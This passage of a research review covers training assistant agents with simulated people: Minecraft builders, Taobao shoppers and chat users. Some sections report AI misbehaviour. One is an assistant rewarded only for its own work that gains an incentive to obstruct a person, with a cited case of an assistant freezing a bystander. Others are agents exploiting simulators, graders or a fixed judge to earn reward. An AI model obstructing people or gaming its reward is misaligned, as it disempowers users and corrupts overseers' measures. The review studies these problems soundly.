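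With the same cloned partner, AssistanceZero built 27.0% of the house, and the pair together completed 79.8%. The partner's building moves fell from 200 to 158. In a smaller comparison, removing the network's memory cut the assistant's share from 25.2% to −0.6%, meaning that the assistant slightly set back the build overall.

### Eight simulated builders

The researchers then compared eight player models. They recorded five people playing 18 games, nine alone and nine with an experienced Minecraft player as a helper who could not see the blueprint. They trained one clone on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on all 18. Three more models added piKL search to these clones. The last two learned to build from reward alone, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero.

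The table gives each model's cross-entropy on human moves, where lower is better, and the share of the house it completed when building alone.

| Player model | Cross-entropy, solo games | Cross-entropy, assisted games | Built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
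| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-trained models built more than twice as much as people in the first five minutes. They also predicted people's moves badly; the PPO model's cross-entropy of 12.23 means that it typically gave the human move a probability of about 1 in 200,000. The clones predicted people best but built far too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. Adding search to the clones made their predictions slightly worse but brought their pace close to that of people.

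This match in pace is partly by design. A setting controls how closely the search follows the clone, and the researchers chose a value that balanced prediction against speed. With other values, the builder completed 36% or 60% of the house in five minutes instead of 44%. A builder that works at the right speed may also still build in the wrong order, and the assistant relies on the order to work out what comes next. The piKL builders also plan as if the assistant will do nothing, so they never deliberately leave it a job, though a person might.

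Eighteen games is very little data for such a complex task. To make the data more varied, the researchers randomly swapped block types in the training examples, so a stone house could become a wooden one. Without this step, the best clone's cross-entropy on solo games rose from 1.89 to 2.41.

### Assistants with unfamiliar partners

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each player model and tested each assistant with all eight models, for 100 games per pair. The assistants had the same goals, reward and learning algorithm, so the main difference between them was the player model used in training. The table shows how many building moves three of the player models made in the tests.

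| Assistant trained with | PPO partner | Clone of all games | piKL, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 389 | 200 | 250 |
| PPO | 401 | 191 | 230 |
| AlphaZero | 434 | 192 | 215 |
| Clone of all games | 529 | 166 | 204 |
| piKL, all games | 450 | 159 | 183 |

With the piKL model as partner, the assistant trained with it saved 67 moves, and the assistant trained with the PPO model saved 20. The pairs completed between 90% and 94% of the house across all eight assistants. The piKL-trained assistant also did at least as well with the clone as the assistant trained with the clone, although the clone predicts human moves better than the piKL model does. Differences of a few moves could be due to chance.

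These results favour player models built from human records, but the test partners that gave the favourable results were built from the same records. The fairest comparison is between the two piKL models that learned from separate sets of nine games. With the solo-game model as partner, the assistant trained with that model saved 56 moves, and the assistant trained with the assisted-game model saved 54. With the assisted-game model as partner, the assistant trained with it saved 77 moves and the other saved 64. Most of the gain therefore carried over to a model fitted to different games, though the same five people played both sets.

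The PPO partner made more moves with every assistant than it did alone. The assistant trained with the clone of all games raised its moves from 389 to 529, an increase of 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues do not explain why. Speed alone cannot be the reason, because the same eight assistants all reduced the work of the AlphaZero partner, which builds just as fast.

### Sixteen people, sixteen houses

For the human study, the researchers chose the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all 18 games. They compared it with an imitation-trained assistant, built in two stages as many chatbots are. A network first learned to predict a cloned builder's moves in 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprint, and then learned to copy the human helper in the recorded games. This assistant barely helped the simulated piKL builder, which made 241 moves with it and 245 alone, compared with 179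 when AssistanceZero helped.

Sixteen people took part, each with a different house that no assistant had seen. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times, once alone and once each with the imitation-trained assistant, AssistanceZero and a human expert. The order varied to balance the effect of practice, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 out of 5, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the expert (90% confidence intervals). AssistanceZero was therefore clearly more helpful than the imitation-trained assistant, but probably less helpful than the expert.

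Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05, one-sided). Laidlaw and colleagues plot this reduction but don't give a figure for it, so it is hard to compare with the 27% reduction in simulation.

People especially liked how the assistant learned from corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one example in which it had built the stone walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the rest. It also dug out a foundation after watching a person mark the outline.

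The study is direct evidence that an agent trained with simulated people can help real people reach a goal that it has to infer. It is weaker evidence about which player model to use, because every participant had the same version of AssistanceZero. An assistant trained with a reward-only builder might have done worse with people, as it did in simulation, but the study didn't test one with people. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine games of expert help, so its poor rating is weak evidence of how well imitation would work with more data.

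### Rewarding only the assistant's own work

Rewarding the assistant only for the correct blocks it places itself made PPO slightly more useful, but it carries a risk. Under the shared reward, a correct block earns a point whoever places it. Under the assistant-only reward, the assistant loses a chance to earn a point whenever the person places a correct block. Suppose ten blocks remain, and the assistant can either let the person place five of them or obstruct the person and place all ten. The shared reward is 10 in both cases, but obstructing the person raises the assistant's own reward from 5 to 10. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous because it may give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from acting.

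They report no sign that this happened. With the altered reward, the cloned player made 200 building moves, the same as when it worked alone. But that assistant built only 3.5% of the house and may have been too weak to take over. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that assistants can learn to obstruct others. In its experiment with simulated players in a simpler grid world, an assistant that served one user could freeze a bystander, and did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

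Counting the person's building moves would not reveal the problem, because obstruction lowers that count too. If the assistant then finished the house alone, the completion score would also be high. A cloned builder cannot complain or leave the game. The shared reward measures only progress on the house, so it does not account for the wishes of someone who enjoys building.

### What a known goal distribution and a correct reward protect against

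As in Overcooked, the game computes the reward without using the player model. The assistant also trains on the same kind of houses it is tested on. Despite these advantages, the PPO-trained assistant saved the piKL partner less than a third as many moves as the best-matched assistant did.

The reason is that the assistant learns to infer the goal from the player model's behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after the person makes move $b$ is

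$$\hat p(g \mid s,b) \propto \hat h(b \mid s,g)\,p(g).$$

Suppose that 20% of houses have a block at a certain spot. In the player model, builders make a particular nearby move 60% of the time if the block belongs there and 10% of the time if it does not. After seeing that move, the assistant calculates the chance that the block belongs there as $0.12/(0.12+0.08) = 60\%$, so it expects to gain 0.2 points on average by placing it. If real people make the move 30% of the time when the block does not belong there, the true chance is one third, and placing the block loses a third of a point on average. The assistant still places it because the player model is wrong, even though the goal distribution and the reward are right.

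If 90% of houses had the block, the same error would hardly matter, because the chance would be about 95% instead of 98%. Knowing the goal distribution therefore reduces the effect of such errors most when the goal is already fairly predictable. Digging out a marked foundation takes much less knowledge of the particular house than adding decorations does.

How badly a wrong player model distorts the inferred goal depends on the type of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in tasks with continuous actions, even a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof places the errors at exactly the actions that the learner observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a smoothness condition, they obtain a reassuring limit. If numbers $g$ describe the true reward and $\tilde g$ the inferred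 one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g-g\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(h(\cdot \mid s,g)\,\|\,\hat h(\cdot \mid s,g))\big],$$

where a larger $c$ means that the probabilities of people's actions depend more sharply on the reward. As the model improves, this limit falls. They also cloned ten people's play in a moon-landing game and treated the clone as the true human. The closer the learner's model came to that clone, the better it inferred the location of the landing pad. But, as with behaviour cloning, the average covers only situations that people reach in their demonstrations.

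A model can predict people's actions better without being better at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid world with eight possible rewards. For participants who knew that a learner would watch them, a model that assumed deliberate teaching predicted moves better than one that assumed ordinary play, but it was no better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan also construct a small example in which the better predictor is worse at inference because the learner assumes that two goals are equally common when one appears twice as often in the data. With the correct frequencies, the better predictor would also infer better. In the experiment, however, it had no advantage at inference even though the learner knew all eight possible rewards.

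The goal distribution may also be wrong outside a controlled test. The participants built houses from the same collection that supplied the training goals, so the study does not show how the assistant would handle a different goal, such as a bridge. *AvE* (2020) warns that an assistant can infer the wrong goal when its list of candidate goals is wrong, and proposes that the assistant instead increase the person's ability to act, without inferring a goal. Dieckow and Murena show that even an assistant that knows the task can leave users worse off than no help if it only suggests the best actions for that task, because users decide which suggestions to accept and what to do instead.

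Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending their method to chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. This extension would weaken both protections, because the reward would depend on a model's judgement and no collection of tasks could cover everything users want.

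## The same method with simulated shoppers and chat users

Like game designers, developers for online shops and chat services have too few people for their agents to practise with, and practising on real customers also costs money and damages goodwill. They therefore train agents with simulated people, which they usually call user simulators.

These cases add evidence that the game studies lack. One agent trained with simulated customers later served real ones on a large shopping site. In another experiment, researchers changed only the simulated user and then had people compare the resulting assistants, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues tested just one version of their assistant with people. The cases also carry a risk that Overcooked and Hanabi do not, because without a game score, the reward often comes from the simulated person's reaction or another model's evaluation.

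### A shop with simulated customers

Taobao is a large Chinese shopping site. A customer types a request, the search engine shows a page of sorted products, and the customer buys something, turns the page or leaves. In *Virtual-Taobao* (2018), Shi, Yu and colleagues treated the search engine as the agent. Its action is a list of numbers that determines how it sorts the products, and its reward is 1 if the customer buys and 0 otherwise. Since reward comes only from purchases, the agent earns false reward if the simulated customers buy too readily.

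The simulator has two parts. The first generates customers, each with a set of features and a search request. One network, the generator, turns random numbers $z$ into an artificial customer $G(z)$, and a discriminator $D$ learns to tell artificial customers from real ones. The standard version of this method mostly produced the commonest kinds of customer, so Shi and colleagues had the generator maximize

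$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z))\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\hat v) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat v \,\|\, v),$$

where $\hat v$ and $v$ are the mixes of customer types among generated and real customers. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ rewards variety, and the last term keeps the mix close to the real one.

The second part determines how each customer responds. It extends GAIL, which would imitate customers' responses to one fixed search engine. But training changes the engine, so the simulated customers must also respond sensibly to engines that real customers have never used. Shi and colleagues therefore trained an imitation of the engine alongside the customer policy, and rewarded the pair for exchanges that the discriminator classified as real.

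The researchers collected about 400 million records by letting a search engine with a random policy serve some of Taobao's real customers. This is an unusual advantage because the records show how customers respond to arbitrary rankings.

Even so, a strong reinforcement learning algorithm could easily overfit the simulator, doing well with simulated customers and poorly with real ones. The simulator was most accurate when the new engine behaved much like the old one, but an engine that copies the old one cannot improve on it. A penalty for moving away from the old policy would need a description of that policy, which is often unavailable. Shi and colleagues noticed that most recorded actions were small, meaning that the numbers in the list were close to zero, so they reduced the reward for large ones:

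$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+\rho\,\max\{\|a\|-\mu,\,0\}}.$$

They set $\rho$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 0.01, so a purchase after an action of size 1.01 earns half a point. If ordinary actions lead to a purchase on 10% of pages, the large action is worth taking only when the simulator predicts a purchase on more than 20%. As long as the unusual actions are also the large ones, the rule discourages them as a KL penalty would, but without needing an anchor policy.

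With real customers, the agent trained under this limit consistently sold more than one trained without it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a safeguard against model exploitation helps with real people, since the human trials of piKL in Hanabi and Diplomacy were too small to be conclusive.

Shi and colleagues then compared their agent with two search engines that learned from the same records without a simulator. One copied the actions that had preceded purchases, and the other also learned to avoid actions that had not. Customers bought something on 9.6% and 9.8% of the pages these engines showed, compared with 10.1% for the agent trained in simulation. The agent raised revenue by more than 2%. The trial is therefore evidence for training with simulated customers over imitating successful rankings, but it did not use real customers to compare different kinds of simulator.

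Shi and colleagues compared their adversarial method with behaviour cloning only in simulation. They trained an agent in a simulator that the adversarial method had built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built the same way from data collected a day, a week and a month later. They then repeated the experiment with simulators all built by behaviour cloning. Both agents lost some of their advantage over a random engine, but the one trained in the behaviour-cloned simulator lost it faster and was worse than random after a month. Because each agent was tested in simulators of its own kind, the results do not show which would have done better with real customers. The declines suggest that a simulator fitted to one day's shopping can go out of date as customers' habits change, which probably would not happen to a model of Overcooked players.

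Virtual Taobao is eight years old, and its simulated customers could respond in only three ways, whereas a chat user can write anything. Most of the recent work starts from language models that can already produce plausible messages.

### Changing only the simulated user

The usual way to simulate a chat user is to instruct a language model to play the part. This requires no human records, so the result is not a player model in the sense used for games. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether it makes a good training partner. They built four simulators from the same 14-billion-weight language model:

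- a basic role-player, which receives a goal and instructions to behave like a typical user;
- a role-player whose first message comes from a real conversation;
- a role-player that also has a real first message but varies in manner, for instance by being impatient or typing carelessly;
- a fine-tuned simulator, trained to predict users' messages in about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots from a public collection called WildChat.

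Fine-tuning here is behaviour cloning in which each action is a piece of text. The fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, much as the cloned cooks got stuck. When this happened, Suh and colleagues regenerated the message with more randomness.

They trained a separate assistant with each simulator, starting from the same small language model. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges. Two other language models then graded, from 0 to 10, how well the assistant had served the user's goal, and their average grade was the reward. As in the Minecraft study, the assistant had to infer the goal. The graders, scoring instructions and learning algorithm stayed the same, so the assistants differed only in the simulator they trained with.

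In the human study, 283 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. At each of at least five turns, they chose the better of two replies and continued from it. They preferred the assistant trained with the basic role-player to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%), and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

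The table compares these results with two automatic tests. In WildBench, each assistant writes the next reply in a held-out human conversation, and language models not used in training check the reply against a list of requirements. The last three columns give the training graders' scores, out of 100, when each assistant talks to a simulated user. The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on later conversations and was not used to train the assistants.

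| Training partner | People: wins against untrained | WildBench: wins against untrained | Score with basic role-player | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Score with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real first message | – | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, real first message and varied manner | – | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
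| Fine-tuned simulator | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The human comparison is good evidence that fitting a simulator to human records can improve an assistant for real users. The assistants had only 3 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial ones, so a stronger assistant might gain less. The human study also covered only writing in English. In WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing. It had no clear advantage in mathematics or programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

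A more capable role-player did not help. Suh and colleagues replaced the language model behind the most varied role-player with newer models of 14 and 32 billion weights. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one in 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons, compared with 61.3% before, but the differences were too small to be significant. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate did rise with size. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons. Larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted users' messages better, so they probably used the extra capacity to imitate people more closely. They tested the effect of size only with WildBench, not with people.

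### What a second simulator can and cannot detect

Testing an assistant with simulators it wasn't trained with resembles testing a game agent with a held-out proxy. The test ranked the assistants correctly here. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator outscored the one trained with the basic role-player across all the simulated users, and it also did better with people. But the test overstated the gain from training with the role-player. With the second fine-tuned simulator, the role-player-trained assistant scored almost 12 points more than the untrained one, although people saw no improvement.

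One likely reason is that the training graders also marked this test. Let $J_q(\pi,h)$ be an assistant's expected score when users behave according to $h$ and the grades follow $q$. If $\hat h$ is the simulated user and $\hat q$ the language-model graders, the error in the simulated score is

$$J_{\hat q}(\pi,\hat h) - J_q(\pi,h) = \big[J_{\hat q}(\pi,\hat h) - J_{\hat q}(\pi,h)\big] + \big[J_{\hat q}(\pi,h) - J_q(\pi,h)\big].$$

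The first bracket is the error from simulated behaviour, and the second is the error from grading. Testing with a different simulator can reveal the first error but doesn't change the second. If the graders score long, tidy answers higher than people would, an assistant can learn to write them and score well with any simulated user. The role-player's assistant gained less on WildBench, which used different graders. This fits the explanation, though WildBench's tasks also differed.

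The table also gives little sign that the assistant trained with the basic role-player had learned a trick that worked only with that partner. Such a trick should have given it an advantage when tested with the role-player, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did just as well in that test, scoring 88.7 against 88.5. The role-player's main fault seems to have been giving too little practice with difficult user behavior. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, scores fell as conversations grew longer, and they fell much faster for an assistant trained with a role-player.

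*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides a clearer sign of exploitation. Zeng, Lu and colleagues trained customer-service agents that look up and change records in a database, with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the customer. The reward came from comparing the database with its correct final state, so it didn't depend on any model's judgment.

The researchers varied the temperature $T$, which sets how random the customer's replies are. If a language model gives a piece of text $b$ the probability $p(b)$ at a temperature of 1, then

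$$p_T(b) \propto p(b)^{1/T}.$$

Suppose two possible texts have probabilities of 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.1, the more likely one appears about 98% of the time. One agent trained with simulated customers at this temperature, and another trained with simulated customers at a temperature of 1.

The agent trained with predictable customers earned more reward and learned faster than the one trained with more random customers. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with a different language model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with predictable customers peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its training reward stayed high. The other agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually became the higher of the two. When the test customer was DeepSeek-V3.2, the same model used in training, the agent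 trained with predictable customers showed no decline.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that reliably drew extra hints from the simulated customer. This is plausible because the simulator receives a full description of the task, but they infer it from the scores and do not identify particular phrasings. They also measured the decline with another simulator, not with people. Still, the theory of the selection effect predicts this pattern, which appeared even though the reward was correct.

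It also limits what can be concluded from LOGIGEN's main result. The final 32-billion-weight agent succeeded 79.5% of the time on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, up from 40.7% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and this test. The final agent trained with the more random customers, which makes severe overfitting less likely, but a test with the same simulator is poorly suited to detecting it.

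### Using the records without a simulator

An assistant can also learn directly from human records, without a simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write only the next reply in real conversations, with the same graders scoring each reply immediately. On WildBench, this assistant beat every assistant trained with role-players and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of the comparisons between the two.

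WildBench favours this method because both involve a single reply to a fixed conversation. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulator. But the human study didn't include the assistant trained without a simulator, so nobody knows whether people would notice the difference. Simulation was clearly more useful with the fine-tuned simulator than with the role-player, but it is less certain that simulation adds much to what the human records already provide.

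Training on whole simulated conversations should in principle help, because an assistant rewarded for each reply separately gets no credit for a clarifying question whose benefit comes two turns later. But longer conversations also give the assistant more chances to lead the simulator into situations its data doesn't cover. Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. This would limit the accumulated error, but the assistant would learn less about long-term strategy.

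### How simulated users differ from people

Language models that role-play users make an agent's work too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people. Both groups played airline and retail customers in the same 165 tasks and dealt with the same agent. The tasks came from an earlier version of the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues used.

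The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, while a person might give only a first name and mention a return. They were also more polite and less varied. Only 1.0% of messages from the language model GPT-4o were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Real customers complained when something went wrong, while simulated ones often politely tried another approach.

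Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. General ability did not reliably make a simulator more human-like, which agrees with the finding that larger role-players trained no better assistants. In a small trial, a more detailed prompt based on the study's findings made some behaviours more realistic but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

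Simulators specially trained to imitate people or play characters did no better, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat, as was the fine-tuned simulator that Suh and colleagues used to train their best assistant. A customer-service task comes with long instructions about orders, dates and preferences, and Zhou and colleagues think the specialized models were too weak at following them. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The two results are compatible, because a model fitted to casual chat can simulate chat users realistically but airline customers poorly.

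Simulated ratings were also too favourable. After each conversation, people and the language model GPT-5.1 rated the agent on scales with three to five points. GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use it again. Using such ratings as a reward would train the agent to please a rater more generous than real people.

Customers' judgments often differed even from the result of a database check. Human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Other researchers have documented mistakes in the benchmark, which may explain some of the disagreement. The study also had only one agent and people playing assigned roles, and it tested simulators for evaluating agents, not for training them. It shows that these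 simulated customers could be easier for an agent than real ones, but it did not measure how much worse an agent would serve people after training with the simulators.

A possible improvement is to train the simulator to pass as human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed a language-model judge a person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, the real message and one from the simulator. The judge gave a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seemed more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one did. The simulator's reward was

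$$r = \frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6}.$$

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn two thirds of a point. Wang and colleagues added this cap after early simulators learned to produce messages that the judge rated much more human than real ones. The simulators had begun to exploit the judge, just as an agent can exploit a player model. The method resembles GAIL, except that GAIL keeps retraining its discriminator as the imitator improves. This judge is fixed, so a simulator can exploit any weakness in it throughout training.

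The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real message. In chat, they picked the simulator's message 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of real messages. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 52%, so the new reward had no advantage there.

A perfect imitation would be picked half the time. The 57% in chat (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%) suggests that the simulator had learned what people expect a human message to look like and slightly exaggerated those features. The cap allows this because a score of 5 still earns more than a score of 4, which is the score for when the judge cannot tell. Wang and colleagues also tested the simulator one message at a time, following a real conversation. They did not use it to train an assistant, and training would lead it into conversations that no person has had.

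### What carries over to games

Some of these lessons apply directly to player models. A simulated person should act with realistic randomness, because the agent can learn to depend on predictable behavior. The test partner should also come from a different source than the training partner. The decline in LOGIGEN appeared only in tests with a different language model, which is another reason to be cautious about tests with clones fitted to the same game records.

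The size of the gains does not carry over to games. Taobao's records included customers' responses to random actions, and few game archives contain similar data. Game researchers could collect it by pairing people with an agent that sometimes acts at random, though players would find it a frustrating partner. Errors also have less room to accumulate in a conversation of five exchanges than in 400 timesteps of Overcooked. A game with an agreed score does avoid the grading errors that a language-model judge introduces.

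The simulated people also tend to err in different ways. Cloned cooks and builders were often less capable than people, whereas role-playing users are too orderly and helpful, so an agent gets little practice at drawing out what a person has not said. Role-playing users resemble self-play partners in that they are competent, are often built from the same kind of model as the assistant, and have not been fitted to records of real users. The comparison by Suh and colleagues is therefore similar to the original one in Overcooked, where training with a clone also produced a better partner for people than self-play did.

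In Overcooked, a large and varied population of artificial partners later did better than a single clone. No one has run an equally thorough test for chat, but early results are less encouraging. In WildBench, the assistant whose role-player varied in manner won only 51.0% of comparisons with the assistant whose role-player did not, which is well within the margin of error. Giving the role-player a real first message helped more. A larger artificial population might still work, since a handful of written personalities covers a much narrower range than the 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play. For now, chat looks more like Hanabi than Overcooked, because what people leave unsaid depends on habits that are hard to work out from the task alone.
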